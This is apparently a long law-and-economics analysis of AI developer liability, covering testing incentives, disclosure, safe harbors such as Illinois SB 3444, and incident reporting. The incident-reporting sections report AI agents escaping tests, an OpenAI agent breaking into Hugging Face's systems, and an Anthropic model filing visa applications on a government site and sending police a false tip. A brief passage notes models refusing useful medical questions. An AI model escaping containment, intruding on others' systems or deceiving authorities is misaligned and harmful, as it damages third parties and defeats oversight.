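Without the test, expected harm is $20 million. With it, society spends $5 million on the test and an average of $12 million on fixes, for a total of $17 million. Testing therefore saves society $3 million.

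The developer's costs are different. Suppose victims win 40% of lawsuits when there are no test records and 90% when there are.

| Developer's choice | Developer's cost if the model is flawed, apart from the test ($ million) | Developer's expected cost, including the test ($ million) | Society's expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Test and fix the flaw | 60 | 17 | 17 |
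| Test and leave the flaw | 90 | 23 | 25 |

If the developer tests and finds the flaw, it will fix the flaw, because the fix costs $60 million and the developer would otherwise expect to pay $90 million in damages. But testing leaves the developer $9 million worse off than not testing, so it doesn't test.

Keeping test records out of court wouldn't solve the problem here. Victims would then win 40% of the time whether or not the developer had tested. A developer that found the flaw would leave it in place, because paying $40 million in damages is cheaper than a $60 million fix. The developer still wouldn't run the test, since it would spend $5 million and change nothing. The records make testing more expensive, but the underlying problem is that victims of an untested flaw win too rarely.

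When a test has other uses, the developer's decision to run it can depend on whether plaintiffs can use the records. Suppose the same test also improves the product, and the improvement is worth $8 million to the developer. If the records are kept out of court, testing has a net expected cost of $5 million, compared with $8 million for not testing, so the developer runs the test. If plaintiffs can use the records, the net expected cost of testing is $9 million, and the developer skips it. Keeping the records out of court would therefore lead to more testing in this case, but the developer would still leave the flaw in place.

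### What the liability rule changes

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) found that strict liability leads injurers to learn as much about risks as they should, according to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). The example fits this finding if victims always win. The developer would then expect to pay $20 million without the test and $17 million with it, so it would gain the same $3 million from testing as society.

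Shavell found that whether a negligence rule encourages testing depends on what the court counts as careless. If the court considered only what the developer knew, a developer that never tested would owe nothing for failing to fix an unknown flaw, so it would have no reason to test. If the court also treated the failure to test as careless, the developer would owe $100 million for a flaw it hadn't tested for, so it would run the test. Judge Hand's formula supports the stricter rule here, since a $5 million test prevents an average of $8 million in harm, after subtracting the cost of fixes.

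A negligence rule can also encourage too much investigation. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that injurers who meet the standard of care escape liability, so learning what the standard requires may be worth more to them than to society.

American courts have treated ignorance as careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling that it was negligent to send out a tugboat without a working radio to receive storm warnings, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. An AI developer therefore can't count on winning a lawsuit by saying that it didn't look for dangers, or that its competitors didn't either.

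Companies may still benefit from ignorance because of the rules on causation. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that those rules reward chemical companies for not studying their products. Someone who blames a chemical for their cancer must prove that the chemical can cause cancer. If the manufacturer never investigated, the evidence may not exist, and one patient can't pay for years of research. Ramakrishnan quotes another law professor, Margaret Berger, on why a company might conclude that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose".

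The comparison with chemicals is weaker for some AI harms. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, the plaintiff's experts, given access to the model, may be able to show in a few days that it behaves this way. Anyone can run such tests on a model with published weights, so its developer can't keep the public from learning how it behaves by choosing not to test it. But such tests can't show that a particular thief used the model.

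Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at most partly remove the incentive to avoid testing. Victims wouldn't have to prove fault, but evidence of fault could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would also become more damaging to the developer, because victims would need to prove little else.

Suppose a test record raises the chance of proving causation from 40% to 90% for a $100 million harm. Under strict liability, the record adds $50 million to the developer's expected damages. Under negligence, if victims who prove causation also prove fault half the time, expected damages rise by only $25 million, from $20 million to $45 million. But if the record also raises the chance of proving fault to 80%, they rise by $52 million, to $72 million. Which rule discourages testing more therefore depends on whether the test mostly shows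 what the model can do or what the developer knew.

Under negligence, a test that finds nothing still has some value to the developer. In the first example, 80% of tests come back clean, and if someone sued over another problem, the developer could use those results to show that it was careful. Testing would pay if a clean record saved the developer more than $11.25 million in other cases. That is plausible for a company with hundreds of millions of users and many lawsuits, but less so for a small laboratory. A clean record is worth much less under strict liability, where it mainly helps against punitive damages.

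Insurance can make ignorance more attractive under either rule. Bajtelsmit and Thistle studied injurers who dislike financial risk and can buy insurance at a fair price. Those who investigate may learn that their activity is dangerous and face higher costs, while those who stay ignorant can buy coverage at an average price. That protection may be worth more to them than the money they would save by matching their precautions to the actual risk. This probably matters less for a large public company, whose shareholders can spread their risks, than for a founder whose whole fortune is in one startup.

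### Why companies reveal good news

A developer that has tested its model must also decide whether to publish the results. One influential theory predicts that it will, even without a legal duty. Suppose every company knows how risky its product is, and buyers know that every company knows. If a company doesn't publish its results, buyers assume its product is as risky as the average among companies that don't publish. The safest of these companies can do better by publishing, which makes the rest look worse. The next safest then has a reason to publish, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the company with the most dangerous product is silent.

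Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show why it can fail. If testing is costly and buyers can't see who has tested, a silent company might be hiding bad results or might have none. In a simplified form of their equation, the harm that buyers expect from a silent company's product is

**s = q × m + (1 − q) × b**

Here *q* is the share of silent companies that haven't tested, *m* is the average harm from an untested product, and *b* is the average harm from a product whose maker is hiding bad results.

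Suppose half of all companies have tested their products, and the expected harm from a product is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. The average expected harm from an untested product is then $50. Solving the equation gives an *s* of about $59, so companies that test and find a lower figure publish it. The other 41% or so of companies that tested stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them apart from companies that never tested.

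A law requiring companies to disclose their test results would give buyers the bad results as well as the good. But Polinsky and Shavell prove that it makes testing less valuable to companies, because they can no longer hide a bad result. Companies that haven't tested also lose less business, since buyers no longer suspect them of hiding anything. Fewer companies therefore test, and buyers may miss good results as well as bad ones. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure may be better for society, depending on the costs and risks. Using an earlier model, Shavell (1994), *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had favored mandatory disclosure by sellers.

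These results hold both without liability and under negligence, because companies in the model always take due care and so never owe damages. Under strict liability, disclosure makes no difference to buyers, because they expect full compensation for any harm and the price already reflects the risk.

The model leaves out the use of test records as evidence, so it describes how the market affects testing rather than how lawsuits do. It also assumes that buyers are the ones at risk. Customers have less reason to care about harm to outsiders, so the market is likely to produce less disclosure about that harm than the model predicts.

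People know that large AI developers test their models. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) described red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, as already widespread. If a developer published nothing about a common test, customers would have good reason to suspect that the result was bad. They'd have less reason to suspect this if the test was new and few of them had heard of it.

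OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that a developer will publish some alarming findings. Henderson and colleagues recount that OpenAI's safety team found early versions of the model would readily help with money laundering and with making a dangerous chemical at home. But OpenAI had not yet finished its safety work on those versions. Telling customers about a danger it has reduced can make a company look careful, so we can't infer from the report whether a developer would disclose a danger it couldn't fix.

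### How lawsuits bring facts to light

Lawsuits can also force disclosure. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that negligence suits do this better than strict liability suits. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to find out what the company knew, which precautions it considered and why it rejected them. Courts can order the company to hand over documents and its employees to testify under oath. Customers, journalists and regulators may then learn what happened. Under strict liability, a plaintiff can win without proving fault and so has less reason to seek this information.

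Deffains and Fluet (2012) reach a similar conclusion with a model of people who care what others think of them. A finding of negligence reveals more about someone's character than an order to pay under strict liability, so concern for reputation does more to encourage care under a negligence rule. Ramakrishnan also cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawsuits helped start investigations that led to car recalls.

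Ramakrishnan proposes letting victims of obvious malfunctions reach a jury without first proving breach. This would give plaintiffs less reason to investigate, but he thinks it's unfair to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because evidence of serious misconduct increases what they can win. Many of the early suits against OpenAI make detailed claims about its internal decisions, which supports his expectation.

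However, a company can pay more in a settlement to keep the facts confidential. Polinsky and Shavell mention work by the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum on companies that settle to keep their products' dangers secret. Negligence cases also give companies a reason to keep fewer safety records, because those records can come out after an accident. If managers expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read every safety memo, they may ask staff to write fewer of them.

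### What OpenAI and Meta did

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI cut its safety evaluation short. It also alleges that Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by a day, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. According to Ramakrishnan, many other suits against OpenAI over suicides or killings make similar claims. One also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

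OpenAI denies that it was careless. In its answer to the Raine complaint, it says it "engaged in thorough safety testing before and after releasing each model". It also says GPT-4o passed tests on users' mental health, and it points to the results it published.

These are the two sides' claims, not court findings. But both sides treat testing as helpful to the developer. The family cites the allegedly short testing period as evidence of fault, and OpenAI cites its test results in its defense. For a well-known danger such as suicide, a developer's lawyers would have good reason to recommend more testing. The complaints also blame the shortened tests on a race with Google, which is a different motive from fear of creating evidence.

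Kierans and colleagues argue more generally that good safety records reduce a careful developer's liability. They cite interviews about nuclear security with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk could significantly reduce its exposure to liability and help it get insurance. But nuclear operators have to satisfy a regulator regardless of lawsuits, so few of them could choose not to investigate their risks. The argument is also strongest for companies whose records show that they fixed the problems they found.

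Meta's handling of its research on young users is stronger evidence of strategic ignorance, although it concerns social media rather than AI models. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Dozens of states sued Meta two years later. In October 2025, a District of Columbia judge found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's potential liability. The judge ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect those communications because it doesn't cover advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta replied that the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

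This was a pretrial ruling on evidence, so it didn't decide whether Meta had broken the law. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable in separate cases over harm to young users, and the plaintiffs in both had relied partly on internal documents. Other companies might decide to act on their internal research into such harm, or to stop doing it.

The Meta ruling shows lawyers trying to control what researchers recorded in research already under way, which is easier to detect than a decision never to begin a study. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers do the same, but his evidence is their incentives and the history of toxic products, not internal documents from AI companies. He also warns against assuming that these companies act only from self-interest, or that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

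### Penalties for failing to investigate

If skipping tests costs developers less than testing, lawmakers could make them pay more for flaws they didn't test for. In the first example, testing costs the developer $17 million on average. Skipping the test costs it $8 million on average, because there is a 20% chance of a flaw that would cost it $40 million. The developer would test if an untested flaw cost it more than $85 million, since 20% of $85 million is $17 million.

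The penalty would have to be large if it applied only when victims won. If victims had a 40% chance of winning, courts would need to add more than $112.5 million to the ordinary $100 million award. If victims of untested flaws won 20% of the time, courts would need to add more than $325 million, which a small developer might not be able to pay.

Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties of this kind for legislatures to consider. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it hadn't discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or hadn't taken reasonable steps to. That would also make it riskier to suppress the warning incidents that Weil's punitive damages depend on. A developer could also owe extra if it hadn't hired competent, independent outsiders to look regularly for the relevant risks. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for that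 failure.

He also suggests penalizing a developer after a catastrophe if it failed to use a precaution that a comparable company had already adopted and that might have prevented the disaster. This would help precautions spread once one developer had adopted them. But it would not penalize developers for skipping a test that none of them runs, and it would give companies a reason to discourage one another from adopting expensive new tests.

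Personal liability could get executives' attention even when a company has too few assets to pay. But insurance may weaken the threat. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research by Bernard Black and colleagues, who found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had paid damages from their own pockets. To make directors bear the penalty themselves, lawmakers would have to limit the use of company insurance to pay it.

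A penalty for not hiring independent evaluators also requires a workable test of independence. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the outside testing organizations and make up much of their staff. He thinks many of these former employees probably still hold substantial financial stakes in their old employers. The organizations also rely on developers to give them access to models voluntarily, so they could lose future work if they write a harsh report. A law could require developers to give qualified evaluators access and let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

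Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully offset the incentive to avoid knowledge. The penalties still depend on a victim being able to identify the developer, prove the case and collect the money. A legislature could instead offer immunity in return for reports, or require the tests.

### When should the law require tests?

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if a government could perfectly regulate how much companies investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find. Disclosure could no longer discourage testing, because companies would have to test anyway. In the first example, a law that required the $5 million test and let victims use the records in court would lead the developer to find and fix the flaw. If the law kept the records secret, the developer would run the test but leave the flaw in place, and society would be $5 million worse off than with no test.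 A testing requirement therefore needs either records that victims can use in court or a regulator that can order a fix.

In practice, regulators don't know exactly which tests are worth their cost. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, which must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. AI regulators would find this harder, because models change quickly and some of the worst dangers are still poorly understood. A developer could satisfy an outdated rule with a cheap test that never finds anything.

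Formal compliance can also hide dangers that people in an industry would rather not discuss. Kierans and colleagues describe research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath the official procedures of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Requiring a fixed list of AI tests could have the same result. Ramakrishnan would therefore give government officials or outside experts the power to check whether developers are investigating seriously, not just whether they have completed a list.

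The value of testing before release also depends on the release mode. Suppose the developer in the example hosts its model, and would notice the flaw after $10 million of harm and fix it for $60 million. Waiting would then cost society an average of $14 million, less than the $17 million cost of testing first. If the developer published the weights instead, it couldn't repair the copies people had already downloaded, so the flaw would cause the full $100 million of harm and testing first would be worthwhile. A test requirement could therefore be stricter for open-weight releases without being biased against them. Waiting makes sense for a hosted model only if the early harm is small and the developer is likely to notice it, so it doesn't make sense for dangers whose first sign could be a catastrophe.

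## Do safe harbors lead developers to take more care or less?

A safe harbor protects developers from lawsuits or fines if they do something the legislature wants, such as testing models or reporting accidents. AI proposals contain four kinds, which differ in what they require and which liabilities they remove.

| Kind of safe harbor | What it asks | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A published safety plan and test summary | Damages, unless the developer was at least reckless | Illinois SB 3444 |
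| Standard or certification | Compliance with a standard, usually confirmed by an outside body | Some or all damages claims | An early version of California's SB 813 |
| Incident reporting | A prompt report and usually a fix | Government penalties, or the use of the report as evidence | US aviation and environmental programs |
| Outside research | Good-faith testing and responsible disclosure of flaws | The researcher's own liability, but not the developer's | Proposals to protect people who test hosted models |

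### What immunity does to the release decision

In the earlier example, strict liability with poor proof led the developer to publish its model's weights, because publishing would net $220 million and hosting only $210 million. Immunity for both release modes would let it keep its full earnings, which are $300 million from hosting and $280 million from publishing. It would then choose hosting, the safer option, and expected harm would fall from $300 million to $100 million.

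The result changes if the developer can reduce the risk from hosting. Suppose a precaution costing $10 million would halve the expected harm from the hosted model. An immune developer gains nothing from the precaution and doesn't buy it. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the developer's expected damages from $90 million to $45 million. Hosting then nets $245 million, which is more than publishing would, so the developer prefers to host even without immunity.

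| Rule (figures in $ million) | Hosting, no precaution | Hosting, with precaution | Publishing | Expected harm from the developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, poor proof | 210 | 245 | 220 | 50 |
| Immunity for both modes | 300 | 290 | 280 | 100 |
| Immunity for open models only | 210 | 245 | 280 | 300 |
| Immunity only for hosts that take the precaution | 210 | 290 | 220 | 50 |

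Granting immunity only to open models does the most damage. It makes publishing worth $280 million, and hosting is worth less than that even with the precaution. Under the negligence rule in the earlier example, hosting would still be worth slightly more, at $282 million.

A harbor that requires the precaution works as well here as strict liability does, but it doesn't encourage care beyond its conditions. If another $5 million would halve the hosted harm again, from $50 million to $25 million, a strictly liable host would spend it to save $22.5 million in expected damages, while a host inside the harbor would save nothing by spending it.

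Lawmakers also can't ask for much in return for immunity that developers barely need. With only the first precaution available, the host nets $245 million under strict liability, so it would accept conditions costing up to $55 million to escape liability. Under negligence, it nets $282 million and would accept conditions costing up to $18 million. Developers that expect never to pay damages, because nobody can trace the harm or because they have few assets, have almost no reason to enter a safe harbor.

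### Why Shavell would keep liability alongside regulation

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) examined what happens when neither regulation nor liability works well alone. A regulator can't tell which injurers are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them. Injurers know their own risks better, but liability doesn't make them careful enough because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

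Suppose a regulator can't tell an ordinary model from a dangerous one. A first safety measure costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm from either model. A second also costs $10 million but prevents $4 million of expected harm from the ordinary model and $40 million from the dangerous one. Developers expect to pay 30% of any harm they cause.

| Rule | Ordinary model | Dangerous model | Net gain to society ($ million) |
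|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Neither measure | Second measure | 30 |
| Regulation alone, requiring both measures | Both | Both | 64 |
| Regulation requiring the first measure, plus liability | First | Both | 70 |
| The same regulation, with immunity for compliance | First | First | 40 |

Liability alone doesn't lead developers to take the first measure, which would save each of them only $9 million in damages. It does make the second measure worthwhile for the developer of the dangerous model, who saves $12 million. The best combination is therefore a fairly low standard for everyone, with liability giving the riskiest developers a reason to exceed it. Immunity for compliance removes that reason, so the regulator must require both measures from everyone to recover most of the loss.

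In another article that year, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell argued that complying with a regulation shouldn't automatically excuse an injurer from liability, because some injurers ought to do more than the regulation requires.

His argument is weaker if liability already makes developers too cautious. A company might make its model refuse useful medical questions because it fears that a jury will wrongly find it liable. If the company knew exactly what the law required, it might let the model answer. A safe harbor can also be harmless if its standard covers nearly every precaution worth taking. That is a strong assumption for frontier AI, since developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, and nobody has a complete list of effective precautions.

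### Does publishing a safety report make a developer safer?

A safe harbor that requires only published tests can lead developers to test without fixing the flaws they find. In the earlier testing example, the developer skipped a $5 million test that might have revealed a dangerous flaw, because skipping it cost only $8 million on average in damages. If the developer can now gain immunity by testing and publishing a summary, even if it leaves the flaw in place, it will pay the $5 million. Society's expected cost then rises from $20 million to $25 million, unless other people can use the published results to protect themselves.

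The usual safeguard is to deny immunity to reckless developers. If a court would call it reckless to release a model with a known flaw, the developer in the example would have to fix any flaw it found to keep its immunity. Joining the safe harbor would then cost $17 million on average, including any fix, so the developer would stay out and not test. The exclusion prevents the worst abuse, but a developer can lose its immunity because it knows about a flaw.

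### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois considered a safe harbor of this kind in 2026. In February, State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill would have protected developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or $100 million of computing.

The immunity covered only "critical harms", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer whose model helped a person rob a bank could therefore still be sued, even if the person stole more than $1 billion.

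The size threshold would have created strange incentives. Suppose a model helped someone make a chemical weapon, and courts awarded $10 million for each death. A developer that had been careless but not reckless could owe $990 million if 99 people died and nothing if 100 did. The Future of Life Institute's model bill does the opposite by reserving strict liability for catastrophes.

A developer qualified only if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol had to describe in general terms how the developer tested for critical harms, which results would trigger action, and how it protected unreleased weights. The developer chose its own tests and thresholds, and it could redact trade secrets.

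Because immunity depended on following the protocol, a developer would have had a reason to promise little in it. A company that committed to 50 demanding tests could lose its immunity by missing one, while a company with a short, vague protocol could easily follow it.

The bill also treated open-weight and hosted releases differently. A protocol had to describe monitoring, but only "to the extent that the frontier model is deployed by the developer". A company that published weights and left hosting to others might have avoided that duty but would have kept the immunity. Even for developers that hosted their own models, the condition that they follow the protocol applied only before release. A host that announced a monitoring plan and later neglected it might still have been immune, unless a court found the neglect reckless.

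The bill would have let a developer skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. This would have spared companies a new report for every small update. But a developer that had evaluated a hosted model might have argued that it could publish the same weights without a new report. A court could have rejected that argument because the bill mentioned risks as well as capabilities.

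Developers with a similar protocol had two other ways to qualify. They could agree to be bound by the requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to their models for evaluation. The federal agreement would at least have let outsiders check the developer's work, but the bill didn't require the developer to pass the evaluation.

OpenAI supported the bill. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. The company said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

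Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). That overstates the bill's scope, because developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. Anthropic preferred another bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable for some serious harms to children.

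Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that it would be very hard to prove that a company had intentionally caused harm through AI. A developer would also have lost its immunity for recklessness, which is easier to prove than intent. Weil objected that developers would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

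By mid-April, Cunningham himself was saying that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). OpenAI told Politico that it wanted a consistent safety framework with penalties like those in California and New York. PPC Land also cites a poll by the advocacy group Secure AI in which 90% of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As the group described it, the question left out the bill's conditions, so the result is weak evidence of what people thought of an exemption with those conditions attached.

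SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Lawmakers instead passed SB 315, an audit law, with overwhelming support from both parties and the backing of AI companies (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, 2026). The governor signed it on July 6 (Legal Examiner, 2026).

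### Certifiers and professional users

Under California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have approved private organizations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. An early version gave certified developers a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back in May 2025.

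A certifier can examine the model itself, not just the developer's description of it, and can revise its standards faster than a legislature can. But if developers choose and pay their certifier, certifiers may compete by being lenient. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax certifier, but perhaps only after an accident exposed the problem. Open-weight models are also hard to certify because a certificate covers the model as the developer released it, and anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards.

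Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It would give developers a narrower safe harbor, protecting them from liability for mistakes their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models, including known limitations, and keep it up to date. Reckless developers would get no protection. Like other pending bills, the bill will lapse in January unless it passes first.

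The RISE Act has a better economic rationale than SB 3444. A doctor can check a model's advice, has a duty of care to the patient, and usually carries malpractice insurance. Published limitations help the doctor decide when to rely on the model. The safe harbor could also keep developers from leaving the medical market, as the polymer suppliers left the market for implants. But the developer would have less reason to fix flaws that the doctor can't detect. The bill also wouldn't help a developer that fears lawsuits from strangers who have been hacked.

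### Did the White House offer relief for reporting incidents?

In March 2026, the Trump administration's policy framework asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In October, the White House task force called incident reporting mandatory but named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

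Accounts of the task force's November 12 meeting differ. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by the software company Emergent, reports that the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. The Reuters account, published in The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), does not mention a 12-month period. It describes a discussion of how banks, energy companies and other critical-infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force separately discussed reporting standards for AI developers.

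The 12-month offer to AI companies is best treated as unconfirmed. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) emphasizes that Reuters described possible approaches, not a new legal protection, and Emergent's article dates the meeting to both November 14 and Thursday, which was November 12. Even if the offer is real, agencies can promise only to withhold their own penalties and can't waive a victim's claim for damages.

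The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already provides a narrower protection. It protects companies from liability for specified monitoring and for sharing details of cyber threats with one another or the government, but not for careless security that may have let an attacker in. The act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it.

### When is it worth reporting an incident?

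Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage to another company. The developer notices, but anyone else has only a 20% chance of tracing the damage to the developer. The regulator's fine is $5 million. Reporting would cost the developer $15 million in damages and fines, while staying silent would cost it $3 million on average. If the regulator waives the fine for developers who report, reporting still costs $10 million, so the developer keeps quiet.

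In a near miss, where the agent escapes but does no damage, reporting costs the developer only the $5 million fine, while silence costs an average of $1 million. Waiving the fine cuts the cost of reporting to zero, so the developer reports. Relief from penalties should therefore bring in more reports of near misses than of accidents with victims. To make the developer in the first case report, the regulator would need to waive the fine for honest companies and charge more than $40 million for concealment, far above New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation.

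Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that records of near misses can show which controls repeatedly come close to failing. He describes October guidance in which three federal agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what an agent did, and look for the root cause. But he warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use the same records, including near-miss reports, against a developer if a similar failure later injured someone.

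Existing reporting duties miss some serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A safe harbor for developers that report incidents could encourage reporting in cases like this one, where no duty applies.

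Companies sometimes report without any promise of protection. Anthropic told the government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website during testing. The department processed none of them and found no compromise of its systems, so Anthropic had little to fear in damages. In another incident that Hoefer describes, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September. Liability relief for reporting wouldn't have shortened that delay much, because Anthropic couldn't report the tip before detecting it.

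### What environmental and aviation programs achieved

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered relief for self-reported violations since the 1990s. Under its audit policy, a company generally has to disclose a violation within 21 days of finding it and correct it within 60. The agency then drops all of the punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, and 75% of it otherwise. This difference rewards companies for looking for violations. The agency can still take back the money a company saved by breaking the rules, and neighbors can still sue. The policy excludes violations that did serious harm.

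Many states went further in the 1990s. Some passed audit privilege laws, which keep a company's audit documents out of court, and some granted immunity from penalties for violations that companies disclosed.

*Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) examines which facilities used the federal policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both enforcement and immunity therefore seem to encourage disclosure. An AI safe harbor might bring in few reports if developers thought they could stay silent without being caught.

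The evidence on what companies disclose is less encouraging. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that self-reported violations were typically minor, often failures to file reports or keep records. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Sarah Stafford found that hazardous-waste facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards. She warned that facilities might disclose strategically to reduce inspections. An AI developer could similarly report a few embarrassing but harmless incidents to earn a regulator's trust.

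In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short also found that regulators turned their attention away from companies that disclosed. Those companies did improve their compliance and environmental performance, so regulators' trust seems to have been justified on the whole. But companies that had already decided to clean up may have been the most likely to disclose, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the policy caused.

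Since 1976, NASA has run a better-known program for American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential reports of safety problems, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalize a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The program receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year, which shows that people will report under such terms, but voluntary reports can't show how many accidents the program prevented.

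Two features of the aviation system would suit AI. The agency that receives the reports doesn't punish anyone, and the protection usually goes to an employee rather than the company that would pay for a crash. An AI engineer who reported a near miss could likewise be protected from penalties and dismissal while the developer stayed fully liable to victims. Federal law also bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. They can still sue the airline and prove the facts in other ways, so investigators can be candid without making the airline immune.

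AI differs from aviation in that the developer's report may be the only evidence that its model caused an injury. A plane crash is hard to hide, and victims know which airline they flew with. If the AI developer's report is kept out of court, the victim may have no case. A rule could solve this by protecting the analysis of what went wrong but letting victims have the logs and the basic facts.

### Protecting outside testers

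People who probe a hosted model for flaws may break its terms of use, lose their accounts, or risk a lawsuit under hacking laws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. A legislature could write those protections into law.

Unlike the other harbors, this one leaves the developer's incentives for care in place and may strengthen them. A developer that ignores a researcher's warning will struggle to convince a jury that it couldn't have known about the danger. Outside testing also gives a company less reason to avoid looking for dangers itself, since others may find them anyway. The Express Tribune reports that some AI companies disclosed escapes by their agents only after independent researchers had found them.

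Anyone can test published weights without the developer's permission, so the protection matters most for hosted models. It would give them one of the main safety benefits of open models without making their weights public. Criminals could claim to be researchers, but lawmakers could limit that risk by excluding anyone who harms users, steals data or demands payment, and by requiring researchers to give the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before they publish it.

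## Have AI companies' release decisions responded to liability so far?

No leading developer is known to have moved toward harder-to-trace releases in 2025 or 2026. If the incentives in the worked examples were strong, developers facing large damages should have done so. Several leading developers published weights and one restricted a dangerous model, but none gave liability as a reason.

### Who publishes weights, and why?

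In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Moonshot seems to want recognition, since its license for an earlier model, Kimi K2, lets almost anyone use the weights but requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. The risk of damages in American courts probably has little influence on the company, because a victim might need a Chinese court to enforce a judgment.

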